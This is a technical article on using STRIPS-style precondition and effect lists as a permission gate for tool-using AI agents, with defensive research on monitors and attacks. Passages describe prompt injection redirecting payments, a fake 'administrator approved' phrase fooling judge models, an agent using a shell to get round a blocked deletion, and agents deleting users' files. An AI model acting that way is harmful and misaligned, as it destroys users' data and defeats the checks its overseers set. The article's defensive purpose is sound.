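# Precondition and effect lists as a permission model for tool-using AI agents

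## Action schemas, the recorded state and the closed-world assumption

A precondition and effect list states which facts must hold before an action and which facts the action makes true or false. Researchers in California devised such lists around 1970 to plan the movements of a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. The same lists can serve as a permission model for an AI agent. A program checks the preconditions of each action the agent proposes against a record of the current situation, and blocks the action if any precondition does not hold in that record.

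Here, an AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. Some of the text the model produces is a tool call, which gives the name of a function and its arguments, such as a function that deletes a file and the file to delete. The surrounding program reads the call, runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input. The model has no other way to reach the disk, so a natural time to check a call is before the program runs it.

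A well-formed tool call can still be a mistake. The model may have misread its task, lost track of what it did forty steps earlier, or followed an instruction planted in a web page. A line in the prompt that forbids deleting files without a backup may make such mistakes rarer, but the same model that chooses the call also has to apply the rule. A gate, which is ordinary code outside the model, avoids this weakness. It stores the current facts about the world as the recorded state, and it returns the same verdict for the same call and recorded state, however the model arrived at the call. For every tool, the gate needs a rule for when a call may go ahead and a description of how the call changes the recorded state. The planning language STRIPS provides a format for both.

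### Where the lists come from

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, or STRIPS, as the planner for Shakey, a mobile robot that a group at the institute was developing in the late 1960s. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) defines a planning problem as having three parts: an initial state, which describes the world at the start; a set of operators, which describe the available actions; and a goal, which is a condition such as "boxes B and C are at location a". The planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds.

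The hard part was representing what an action leaves unchanged, which is known as the frame problem. An earlier SRI planner by Cordell Green expressed actions as axioms of logic, but an axiom about where the robot goes does not imply that the boxes stay where they are. In *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the finished program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) pointed out that Green's system needed a further axiom stating that objects keep their places when the robot moves, and that it might have to prove again after every move that a given box was still where it had been. They avoided this by naming only the relations that an action affects and treating all others as unchanged. A simple mechanism outside the logic then computes the next state.

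For example, their operator for pushing an object k from place m to place n has the precondition that the robot and k are both at m. Its delete list, the facts to remove from the state, contains those same two facts. Its add list contains the facts that the robot is at n and that k is at n. Because k, m and n are parameters, this one description, called an action schema, covers every push of every object. Replacing the parameters with particular objects and places gives a ground instance, which describes one specific action. A tool is like an action schema and a tool call is like a ground instance, because the tool has parameters and each call fills them in.

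Unlike a planner, a gate does not need to search or use a goal, because the model proposes the actions. It takes from STRIPS only the test of whether an action is applicable and the rule for updating the state.

### The update rule and a disk-cleanup agent

Suppose an agent's job is to free disk space. Three kinds of fact describe its world: file(f) means that f is on the disk, backed_up(f) that a copy of f exists elsewhere, and shared(f) that other people use f. The agent has two tools.

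| Action schema | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| back_up(f) | file(f) | backed_up(f) | (empty) |
| delete(f) | file(f), backed_up(f), not shared(f) | (empty) | file(f) |

Unlike any of Shakey's preconditions, the last two preconditions of delete(f) express what the disk's owner permits. Shakey cannot push a box from a place where the box is not, but an agent can delete an unsaved or shared file as easily as any other.

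Write s for the recorded state, a set of ground facts. A call is applicable in s if every fact that its preconditions require is in s and every fact that they exclude is absent from s. If the call is applicable, the new recorded state is

s′ = (s − Delete) ∪ Add,

that is, s without the facts on the delete list, and then with the facts on the add list. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, condensed the rule into one axiom in his note *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985). If the precondition fails, a fact is in the database after the action exactly when it was there before. If the precondition holds, a fact is in the database afterwards exactly when the action added it, or when it was there already and the action did not delete it.

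When a fact is on both the add list and the delete list, the order in which the lists are applied matters. In *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, Abdulaziz and Lammich apply deletions first, so that the addition prevails, and remark that planning researchers seem to agree on this. Suppose a tool moves a file between folders, and its effects delete the old location from the record and add the new one. If a call names the same folder as both source and destination, deleting first keeps the file's location in the record, whereas adding first would remove it even though the file never moved.

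Now let the disk hold three files, notes, draft and budget. Only budget has a backup, and only budget is shared:

s₀ = {file(notes), file(draft), file(budget), backed_up(budget), shared(budget)}.

The agent first calls back_up(notes). The single precondition, file(notes), is in s₀, so the call is applicable. The delete list is empty and the add list contributes one fact:

s₁ = s₀ ∪ {backed_up(notes)}.

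Next the agent calls delete(notes). Both file(notes) and backed_up(notes) are in s₁, and shared(notes) is not, so this call is applicable too. It removes file(notes) and adds nothing:

s₂ = {file(draft), file(budget), backed_up(budget), shared(budget), backed_up(notes)}.

The fact backed_up(notes) survives the deletion because it is not among the effects of delete(f). This is correct, since the copy still exists. All the facts about draft and budget carry over for the same reason. In s₂ the gate would block delete(draft) because draft has no backup, and delete(budget) because the file is shared. It would also block a second back_up(notes) because there is no longer a file to copy. No sequence of these two tools can change a fact about sharing, since neither schema lists one as an effect, so the gate's record of which files are shared stays as somebody first entered it.

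### Facts that are missing from the record

The check on delete(notes) succeeded partly because the recorded state contained no entry shared(notes), so the gate treated that fact as false. This follows from the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the recorded state is false. Foo, Peppas and Zhang write in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS* that the assumption makes every state effectively complete. Three files and three kinds of fact allow nine possible facts. The state s₀ lists five, so the other four are false.

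The closed-world assumption keeps the record short. If twenty of the hundred thousand files on a disk are shared, the record needs only twenty entries about sharing. Without the assumption, it would also need a "not shared" entry for every other file before the agent could delete it.

In the 1971 program, by contrast, the world model was a collection of logical formulas, and an operator was applicable only if a theorem prover could derive its precondition from them. Negative facts also had to be derived, for instance from the general rule that an object in one place is not in another. Fikes and Nilsson's delete list named what "might no longer be true", so deleting a fact withdrew support for it without asserting the opposite. In the simplified STRIPS that later became standard, a state is just a set of facts, and a deleted fact is false. If a schema writer is unsure of a tool's result and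 puts a doubtful fact on the delete list as a precaution, the closed-world assumption therefore makes that fact false, and a "not" in another schema's preconditions can then succeed because of it.

*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) proves that the closed-world assumption makes no difference to conditions without negation, implication or equality. The precondition of back_up(f) is one such condition. If file(f) is missing from the recorded state, the call fails whether the gap means "false" or "nobody recorded it". In the cleanup example, the assumption matters only for not shared(f). There, a missing shared(f) counts as false and satisfies the condition, so an incomplete initial state can give the agent permission to delete a shared file.

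Two later languages extend the format. Edwin Pednault proposed the Action Description Language (ADL) in the late 1980s. It allows effects that occur only if a further fact holds, and it treats unmentioned facts as unknown instead of false. Drew McDermott and colleagues created the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) in 1998 for a planning competition. It gave planners a common syntax for schemas, initial states and goals.

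### The classical assumptions

Nothing in the update rule touches the disk. The tool changes the disk, and the gate separately changes its record. Fikes and Nilsson drew this line in a footnote of 1971, where they distinguished an operator, which transforms a model of the world, from the action routine that makes the robot move. Whether model and world stay in step depends on conditions that planning researchers call the classical assumptions:

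- The initial state is complete and correct. It contains every true fact of the kinds in use, and no false one.
- The agent is the sole cause of change. Between one call and the next, nothing happens that the lists do not account for.
- Effects are deterministic. A call whose preconditions hold does what its lists contain, every time.

Two decades later, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) added in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that STRIPS allowed only one action at a time and treated each as instantaneous. They called the program "extremely limited" and suggested that such severe simplifications were perhaps necessary for any early progress.

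When Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the expected one because the model, the robot's motors and wheels, or both were inadequate. So the SRI group added an execution monitor. Working backwards from the goal, it computed which facts had to hold after each step for the rest of the plan to succeed, and during execution it checked only those. It could then skip a step that had become unnecessary, retry one that had failed, or return the problem to the planner. The monitor assumed that sensor readings were correct, and when it could not determine whether a fact was true, it did not try to gather more data. Still, a gate that only applies the update rule after each call checks less than Shakey did, because it never compares its record with the disk.

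### When a schema is sound

Fikes and Nilsson conceded in 1993 that their solution to the frame problem had been "vague and flawed", and credited the logician Vladimir Lifschitz with making it precise. Lifschitz's 1987 paper, *On the Semantics of STRIPS*, defines when an action's description is sound. The action must be possible in every state of the world where the precondition is true. Afterwards, everything on the add list must be true, and every basic fact that was true before and is not on the delete list must still be true.

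This version protects only true facts, which is enough as long as preconditions never contain a "not". Abdulaziz and Lammich allow negation, so they also require that a false fact stay false unless it is on the add list, and that a fact on the delete list be false afterwards unless the add list restores it. For delete(f), the combined condition is that whenever f is on the disk, has a backup and is not shared, the call succeeds, removes f, and changes no other recorded kind of fact for any file.

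Whether a schema is sound depends on the vocabulary of facts as well as on the tool. Suppose someone adds a new fact, only_copy(f), meaning that f is on the disk and has no backup, and correctly records it for notes in s₀. The call back_up(notes) makes it false, but the schema for back_up predates the new fact and does not delete it, so s₁ contains both backed_up(notes) and only_copy(notes). In his note, McCarthy credits Lifschitz with observing that adding true statements to a STRIPS database can make it inconsistent later, unless some action deletes them when they stop being true. The 1971 program avoided this by dividing facts into primitive and derived ones. Schemas had to update only the primitive facts, and each derived fact listed the primitive facts it rested on, so that it lapsed when one of them did. A gate can likewise compute only_copy(f) from file(f) and backed_up(f) whenever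 it needs it.

By Lifschitz's theorem, if every schema is sound and the initial record is true of the world, then the world allows any sequence of calls that passes the precondition checks, and the final record is also true of the world. The proof goes one call at a time. If the record is true before a call, any precondition that holds in the record also holds in the world. By soundness, the call then succeeds and the updated record is true of the resulting world, so the same argument applies to the next call. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote out this proof in *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, part of their *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (2020), for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every inference.

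Machine checking is useful even for rules this short, because hand-written checkers can get them wrong. The rule for applying an action takes 3 lines in Isabelle and 75 in VAL, an established plan validator written in C++, and Abdulaziz and Lammich found faulty plans that VAL accepted as correct. Richer models of action take far more work to verify. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), which deals with actions that take time, needed 43,000 lines of Isabelle for its implementation and proofs, compared with 17,500 for an earlier verified classical planner.

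The theorem depends on all the classical assumptions. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* builds in determinism and sole agency by modeling an action as a function from one state of the world to at most one next state, which rules out a second outcome or interference by anyone else in between. The theorem also explicitly assumes that the record of the initial state is complete and correct, both in what it contains and in what it omits. For the cleanup agent, every file without a shared entry in s₀ must really be unshared.

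## Checking preconditions before each tool call

Suppose for now that the classical assumptions hold, so that the recorded state always matches the world.

### The gate step by step

For every tool call that the model produces, the gate goes through six steps:

1. It intercepts the call. The program that runs the agent hands the call to the gate instead of running the tool.
2. It binds the arguments. It finds the action schema for that tool and puts the call's arguments in place of the parameters. If the tool has no schema, it blocks the call.
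3. It tests each precondition against the recorded state s.
4. If a precondition fails, it blocks the call, leaves s unchanged and returns an error message to the model.
5. If all preconditions hold, it runs the tool.
6. If the tool reports success, it applies the effect list to s. If the tool reports failure, s stays the same. (Tools can also report wrongly, which a later section takes up.)

Each precondition is a separate fact, so the gate can report which one is missing in its error message. In the cleanup example, the gate blocks delete(draft) and reports that backed_up(draft) is missing. The model has what it needs to plan the next step from this message, so the gate doesn't have to do any planning. The agent can then call back_up(draft) and repeat the deletion, which now passes.

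*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) presents almost the same loop in an algorithm for scripts, bots and agents. The gate checks each call against a set of rules and a stored state of budgets and earlier calls, runs the tool, and then updates the state. When it refuses a call, it returns a reason and a hint for fixing the call. Besides allowing or denying a call, it can ask a person for approval or change the call before running it.

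The binding step is easy to get wrong because a record holds facts about files, while a call contains only text. The names "budget" and "./budget" may refer to the same file, but if the gate compares them as plain text, it finds no facts about "./budget". The schema for delete(f) still blocks the call, because it requires file(f), which is missing too. A schema whose only precondition was not shared(f) would let the call through, because the closed-world assumption treats every unknown name as unshared. The gate therefore has to convert each argument to one standard name before looking it up.

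Many models can propose several calls in one turn. If two calls depend on the same one-time approval and the gate tests both before it updates the record, both will pass. Steps 3 to 6 must therefore finish for one call before the gate tests the next, or the gate must reserve the approval for the first call as soon as that call passes its test.

### Executability and authorization conditions

The call delete(f) has two kinds of preconditions. The fact file(f) is an executability condition, because the call cannot work without it. The conditions backed_up(f) and not shared(f) are authorization conditions, because they express what the disk's owner permits.

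The difference shows when a condition is missing from the schema. If the schema omitted `file(f)`, the gate would let the agent try to delete a file that does not exist, and the tool would normally return an error. If it omitted `not shared(f)`, the tool would delete a colleague's file and report success.

Checking that a schema is sound by Lifschitz's definition does not reveal a missing authorization condition. Take a version of delete(f) whose only precondition is file(f). Whenever f is on the disk, the call succeeds, removes f and changes nothing else on record, so the schema is sound. Lifschitz's theorem then guarantees that every call the gate lets through will work and that the record will stay true, but not that anyone wanted the call to happen. Testing the tool can reveal errors in its executability conditions, but it can't reveal missing authorization conditions, because the owner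 decides what those are.

The test scenarios in *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keep the task, tool and arguments fixed, and separately vary whether the stated policy permits the call and whether the call can execute. If a forbidden call cannot execute, the tool's failure prevents the harm, so a separate safeguard is needed only for forbidden calls that can execute.

### Where the check has to sit

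In McCarthy's axiom, an inapplicable action changes nothing, so it is harmless. A real tool doesn't check the preconditions in the schema. If a call to the delete tool bypasses the gate, the tool will delete the file even if there is no backup, and the record will still list the file.

The gate that checks preconditions must lie on the only path to the tool. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a study of monitors that watch a running program, states two related requirements. The monitor's input must correspond to everything the program does, which is known as complete mediation, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor's state or rules, which is known as isolation. An agent with a file-writing tool breaks isolation if that tool can write to the file that holds the gate's recorded state.

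Complete mediation takes some work in current agent systems, because tools come from the host program, plugins, external servers, and other agents that the first one starts. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that sends calls from all these sources through one permission check in the host program. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety for the runtime, which still relies on the tools themselves being secure.

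*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared two places to put the same check, using 97 banking tasks in which an agent serves a customer played by another language model. The agent must confirm the customer's identity before it changes anything in the bank's database. A task counts as a success only if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent made all the required calls.

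One agent is a state machine that moves through phases such as triage, verification, planning and execution. In each phase, the model can use only some of the tools. When the agent enters the execution phase, the code checks a flag for the customer's identity and sends the agent back if the flag is not set. But the code has to infer the phase from the progress of the conversation. If it infers the wrong one, the model can issue a write without the identity check.

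Another agent has no phases, and the model may use every tool at any time. A single rule guards the tools that write to the database: until an identity check has succeeded, the program intercepts every write and asks the model to verify the customer instead. This is a gate with one authorization condition. Lim and colleagues ran both designs, and an agent with no added control, on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro:

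| Agent | Tasks with a write before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Precondition on the write tools | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

None of the 467 writes under the precondition came before verification. The design guarantees this, so the count mainly confirms that the code works. Task success did not fall, which is more informative. It rose from 0.462 to 0.490, but this is within the noise, since Lim and colleagues found that repeating a run can shift the outcome by about three tasks. By contrast, the state machine lost more than half of the successes and prevented nothing.

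The comparison covers only one model and one run, and the agent received all the relevant bank documents in advance. This model seldom broke the rule, so the gate rarely had to block anything. Under the same conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 without any control wrote too early in 41.7% of tasks. Written instructions in the prompt cut that to 15.6%, but task success fell from 0.250 to 0.156. Lim and colleagues did not test the gate on Haiku, where it would have had far more early writes to block.

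Asking a model before each call whether the call is permitted may not stop it from making a forbidden one, because a model can answer correctly and still prefer the forbidden call. Chen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, of 24 to 32 billion parameters, on 60 scenarios each. In every scenario, the call would work but the policy forbade it. They posed each scenario once as a question to answer with "allow" or "block", and once as a choice of the next tool call. Qwen3-32B answered "block" and still preferred the forbidden call in 16 of the 60 cases, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

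The models still had the relevant information when they chose. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations during the judgment could also tell safe from unsafe cases during the choice. But when Chen and colleagues altered the activations to push the judgment toward "block", the preference for the call moved only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as it did with changes aimed directly at the choice. They measured preferences by scoring candidate calls, not by running an agent, so the counts do not measure how often real violations occur. The counts do show that a correct verdict from the model cannot replace a program that acts on the verdict. A "block" message supplied from outside strongly shifted the models' choices, which is some reason to think that a gate's error messages will also steer an agent away from repeating the call.

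### Rules that an allow-list cannot express

The simplest permission model is an allow-list of tool names, which either permits or blocks a tool for the whole task. A gate with effect lists can permit a tool at one point and block it at another, because one call can add or delete a fact that a later call needs.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that is only slightly more complex than an allow-list. Its state is the set of tools the agent currently holds. Trusted input can add tools to the set, and reading untrusted content removes some of them, either permanently or until they are granted again. In this report's terms, every tool t has the precondition holds(t), and the schema for reading a web page has holds(send_email) on its delete list. After the agent reads a web page, it can no longer send email, whatever instructions the page contains.

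Other familiar rules need only slightly richer schemas:

| Rule | Action schema | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | verify(c) | customer(c) | verified(c) | (empty) |
| | update_account(c) | verified(c) | (empty) | (empty) |
| Single-use approval | pay(r, a) | approved(r, a) | paid(r, a) | approved(r, a) |
| Budget | send_email(m), using slot k | slot(k) | sent(m) | slot(k) |
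| Separation of duties | submit(p, i) | not invoice(i) | invoice(i), submitted(p, i) | (empty) |
| | clear(p, i) | invoice(i), not submitted(p, i) | cleared(i) | (empty) |

The schemas for order refine the banking rule by naming the customer in the fact verified(c), so verifying one customer does not give access to another's account. A gate that recorded only that some verification had succeeded would allow that access.

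A call that pays amount a to recipient r has approved(r, a) both as a precondition and on its delete list, so a second, identical payment fails until somebody approves it. This works only if no tool available to the agent has approved(r, a) on its add list. The approval has to come from outside, for instance from a person who clicks a button in a separate window.

A budget of three emails starts with the facts slot(1), slot(2) and slot(3). The gate deletes any one free slot for each email, so none is left for a fourth. Limiting sums of money requires arithmetic, which plain STRIPS lacks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a counter for each recipient and day. The precondition for a new transfer is spent + v ≤ c, where spent is the counter, v is the amount of the transfer and c is the cap. The effect adds v to the counter.

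Separation of duties means that no one may both submit an invoice and approve it for payment. The parameter p identifies whoever makes the call. The surrounding program must set p, because a model that could choose it could submit an invoice and then approve it under another name.

Two rule languages from 2025, Progent and AgentSpec, put similar checks between an agent and its tools. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Progent as a language for fine-grained permissions that a program evaluates without calling a model, and AgentSpec as a way to list actions that are allowed, forbidden, or conditionally allowed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) objects that such defenses have no shared formal meaning for rules that span several calls. Developers must rewrite those rules for each application, in ordinary code that is hard to audit or reuse.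 Effect lists supply one such meaning because they define exactly the state each call leaves for later checks. Formal rules also let developers prove properties of a policy before any agent runs, as *Tether* (2026) does with the proof assistant Lean.

### Permissions that a call uses up

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) bases its entire gate on permissions that are used up as the agent acts. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each one specifies a tool, where the sensitive arguments must come from, and how many times the agent may use it. If the user asks for a payment of $100 to BillPay, the permission covers one call to send_money with exactly that recipient and amount. If an instruction hidden in a tool's output then leads the agent to propose sending $100 to Mallory, the gate blocks the call because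 the recipient is wrong, even though the tool and amount are right.

The gate is a Petri net, a model of computation in which each step removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others, much as an action deletes and adds facts. Unlike a set of facts, a net can hold several identical tokens. A STRIPS gate would have to number two approvals of the same payment, because otherwise they would merge into one fact.

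ToolFence's state consists of the current stage of the task, the unused permissions and the data that tools have returned. A call passes if the task is at the right stage, a permission covers the tool and has at least one use left, and each sensitive argument has the approved value or appears in the output of the approved source. The agent can therefore take an account number from a bill if the bill is the approved source, but nothing in the bill can add a permission.

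The gate checks the preconditions and reserves one use of the permission in a single atomic step, and only then runs the tool. If the tool succeeds, the use is consumed. If the gate can confirm that the call never ran, it makes the use available again. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone finds out what happened. An agent that loses the reply to a payment therefore cannot pay twice by retrying, but it sometimes has to wait even though the first payment never went through.

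To see what each check contributes, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized and 227 legitimate proposals and added the checks one at a time. The unauthorized ones came from two benchmarks, the banking tasks of AgentDojo, which plants hostile instructions in the data that agents read, and Agent Security Bench. The table gives the share of unauthorized proposals that passed:

| Checks in force | AgentDojo banking | Agent Security Bench |
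|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| and source of arguments | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| and stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| and remaining uses | 6.0% | 0.0% |

No version rejected a legitimate proposal. The large drops in the last two rows partly reflect how Li and colleagues built the test, since they deliberately included repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage. Still, a check on the tool alone cannot catch either kind. The five illegitimate proposals that passed every check all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so the value came from the source the permission required.

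On the full AgentDojo benchmark, with the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded in 21.2% of cases without a defense and in none with ToolFence, while success on tasks without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On AgentLAB, a benchmark where attackers spread their instructions over many records, 29.4% of attacks succeeded despite ToolFence. The check follows fixed rules, but its protection depends on permissions written by a language model. When the first list of permissions lacks something the agent needs, another model may grant it, and in a long attack the harmful step can look like a necessary part of the task. Li and colleagues could not simply drop these later grants, because without them agents on the model Llama 3.3 70B completed fewer tasks under attack (35.8%) than agents with no defense (40.1%).

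### Why a gate can only prevent

All the rules so far forbid something. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only rules of this kind if it works by observing the steps of a running program and halting the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has no information about the program's future steps or about what the program would have done in other runs, so any policy it enforces must meet three conditions.

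- The policy must judge each run by itself. A rule against leaking a secret through public output fails this condition, because whether the output reveals the secret depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different.
- If the policy rejects a finite run τ, it must reject every continuation of τ. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor cannot let τ pass in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
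- If the policy rejects a run σ, it must already reject some finite beginning of σ. Otherwise the monitor never reaches a point at which it could step in.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties. Informally, they state that some bad thing never happens, and every violation has a definite moment after which it cannot be repaired. "No write before verification" is a safety property because the first early write violates it. Schneider uses a payment to illustrate a policy that is not a safety property. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything other than serving that customer, but it cannot force the seller to provide the service, because the seller can simply stop.

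The monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. The rule "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" has a definite moment of violation, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

A gate differs slightly from these monitors because it blocks one call and lets the agent continue. Schneider notes that letting a monitor notify the program instead of ending it would not change which policies are enforceable. Ray proves a matching result for gates on irreversible tool calls. A gate that must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the policy can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it has enough memory to tell whether a run has violated the policy so far.

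For a precondition checker, that memory is the recorded state. With n possible ground facts there are at most 2ⁿ recorded states, so the nine possible facts in the cleanup example allow at most 512. If two histories lead to the same recorded state, the checker gives the same verdict for both on every later call. If a rule has to treat them differently, the schemas need another fact. A fixed allow-list has only one state, so earlier calls never affect its verdicts.

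Schneider also shows that monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies at once, so several people can add preconditions to the same schema without weakening each other's rules. But blocking more calls never violates a safety property, so even a gate that blocks every call satisfies every safety property. Proving that a gate enforces its rules therefore doesn't show that the agent can still do its job.

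Sigdel and Baral measured how checks affect violations and task success in 225 simulated runs with deliberately inserted violations and tool faults. Checks on argument types, and lists of allowed and denied tools, prevented none of the violations and left task success at 35.6%. Rules about argument values and budgets prevented 59.7% of violations, but task success fell to 13.3%. Adding human approvals and removing secrets from outputs raised prevention to 68.1% and lowered task success to 6.7%. The runs replayed fixed sequences of calls, so task success might fall less for an agent that can read an error message and try something else.

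### What still gets through

The clearest gap is a duty to act at some point in the future. Ray uses the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a proposed payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would avoid this problem, but a gate that must decide at once, before an irreversible call, can't wait.

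A gate can make the duty a condition of another action. Suppose pay(r, a) adds the fact unconfirmed(r, a), confirm(r, a) deletes it, and the agent may declare its task finished only when no such fact remains. The agent then cannot claim success with a confirmation outstanding, though it can still crash or run out of time between the payment and the confirmation. TraceGrant, by Liao and colleagues, uses this type of mechanism. It keeps a ledger of what the user's request requires, compares it with the results of the tool calls, and accepts a final answer only when every required item is complete.

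Precondition checks can also miss harmful text inside a permitted argument. They can compare an email's recipient with a list, but the body is free text. Liao and colleagues distinguish arguments that determine what a call affects, such as an account or an amount, from those that only carry content, and they leave the confidentiality of the content to other defenses. Ray considers a rule against sending personal data to unapproved recipients. The gate can check the recipient exactly, but checking whether the text contains personal data requires a fallible judge, usually another language model.

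One can record such a judge's answer in the state as a fact, but the gate will then apply it even when it is wrong. When Ray added a short phrase to the text that the judges saw, suggesting that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A strict judge can also lower task success. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate with a small model as judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

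The gap is widest when one tool is general enough to do the work of the others. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages holds only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Suppose the cleanup agent also has a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. The gate blocks delete(draft) because draft has no backup. The agent then runs a command that deletes the file, or overwrites it with nothing, or starts a script that does either. The agent need not be malicious to do this, since a capable agent should try another route after an error in most situations.

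Filtering the text of commands blocks only the commands that somebody anticipated. Sigdel and Baral's sample rules block shell commands that match a few dangerous patterns, such as forcibly deleting files from the root of the disk or formatting a drive. A short program that deletes the same files one by one matches none of these patterns. Nobody can write an effect list for a tool that runs any command, so even after a harmless command, the record may no longer match the disk. The gate's later checks all depend on that record.

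The reliable fix is to restrict what the general tool can do. If the operating system gives the shell only read access to the files, delete(f) is again the only way to remove one, so its preconditions apply to every deletion.

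## Protecting conditions from an agent's side effects

The preconditions of delete(f) cannot protect the backups, even if every deletion from the disk has to go through delete(f). Suppose the cleanup agent also has a tool erase_backup(f), which frees space on the backup drive. Its only precondition is backed_up(f), which is also on its delete list. The agent can back up the file notes, delete it from the disk and then erase the backup. Each call meets its preconditions, but the file is lost.

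Because the effect lists already record what every tool changes, the designer can state once which condition must stay true, and the gate can identify the calls that would break it. Otherwise, the designer would have to add file(f) as a precondition of erase_backup(f), then find and fix every other tool with the same problem.

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) developed this idea for software agents that carry out requests with UNIX commands. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In their example, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

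Such accidents now happen with language models. *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) describes an assistant that deleted 700 gigabytes when a developer wanted it to clear junk from a computer. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on similar reports about OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Most often, the agent had full access and no sandbox. The model tried to set the variable that holds the user's home directory to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

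### The definition of dont-disturb

Weld and Etzioni make the classical assumptions. A constraint dont-disturb(C) protects a condition C, and if C contains variables, it covers every object that could take their place. Their constraint for the disk example, in the vocabulary of the cleanup agent, is

dont-disturb(backed_up(f) ∨ file(f)),

where ∨ means "or". Everything that starts out as a file or a backup must remain at least one of the two.

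For the formal definition, let W₀ be the logical theory that describes the initial state, and let Wⱼ describe the world after the j-th of n actions. A substitution θ puts particular objects in place of the variables, so Cθ is one instance of C, such as backed_up(draft) ∨ file(draft). The sequence of actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

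The symbol ⊨ means "entails", that is, Cθ is true in every situation that fits the theory. If the recorded state is complete, only one situation fits it, and the gate can look up whether Cθ is true. In s₀, the files notes, draft and budget are all on the disk, so all three instances are true and must stay true after every call.

The agent is responsible only for violations it causes. Weld and Etzioni imagine a constraint that none of Gore's files be readable. If Gore's .plan file is already readable when the agent starts, the agent need not protect it, but it may not make any of his other files readable.

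Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because each one requires only that what is already true stay true, and an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Rules that require a condition to hold over some period can contradict each other, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of them does. As with preconditions, several people can add dont-disturb constraints independently, but together they may leave the agent no way to do its task.

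As an extreme case, Weld and Etzioni offer dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", which they intend to forbid any change to P. Taken literally, their definition makes this constraint forbid nothing, because no consistent theory entails a contradiction. It works as they intend if P(x) and ¬P(x) are two separate constraints.

Comparing everything with the initial state also leaves new files unprotected. A file that the agent creates during the task did not exist at the start, so the agent may delete it. That suits temporary files, but the agent may also delete a summary that the user asked it to write. To protect such a file, the gate would have to add the file's instance of the condition to the protected instances as soon as the file exists, which goes beyond the definition.

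### Computing a violation

Testing every instance after every call would be slow on a disk with a hundred thousand files. Weld and Etzioni use a function, violation(E, C), that returns the circumstances in which a single effect E breaks a condition C. The result "true" means E always breaks C, and "false" means it never does. Any other result is a logical expression describing when E breaks C.

The delete list of delete(f) contains file(f), so the effect of the call is ¬file(f). This makes the second half of backed_up(f) ∨ file(f) false, and the whole condition then depends on the first half. The effect therefore breaks the condition exactly when f has no backup:

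violation(¬file(f), backed_up(f) ∨ file(f)) = ¬backed_up(f).

The same calculation for all three tools gives:

| Call | Effect | The effect breaks the condition if |
|---|---|---|
| back_up(f) | backed_up(f) | false (never) |
| delete(f) | ¬file(f) | ¬backed_up(f) |
| erase_backup(f) | ¬backed_up(f) | ¬file(f) |

The last row catches the loss of notes, although nobody wrote a rule about erasing backups.

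The gate has to evaluate the protected condition in the state the call would produce, which it can compute from the effect list before running the tool. For example, a tool might copy a file to tape and remove the original in a single call. This call is safe because a backup will exist when it finishes, even though none existed before.

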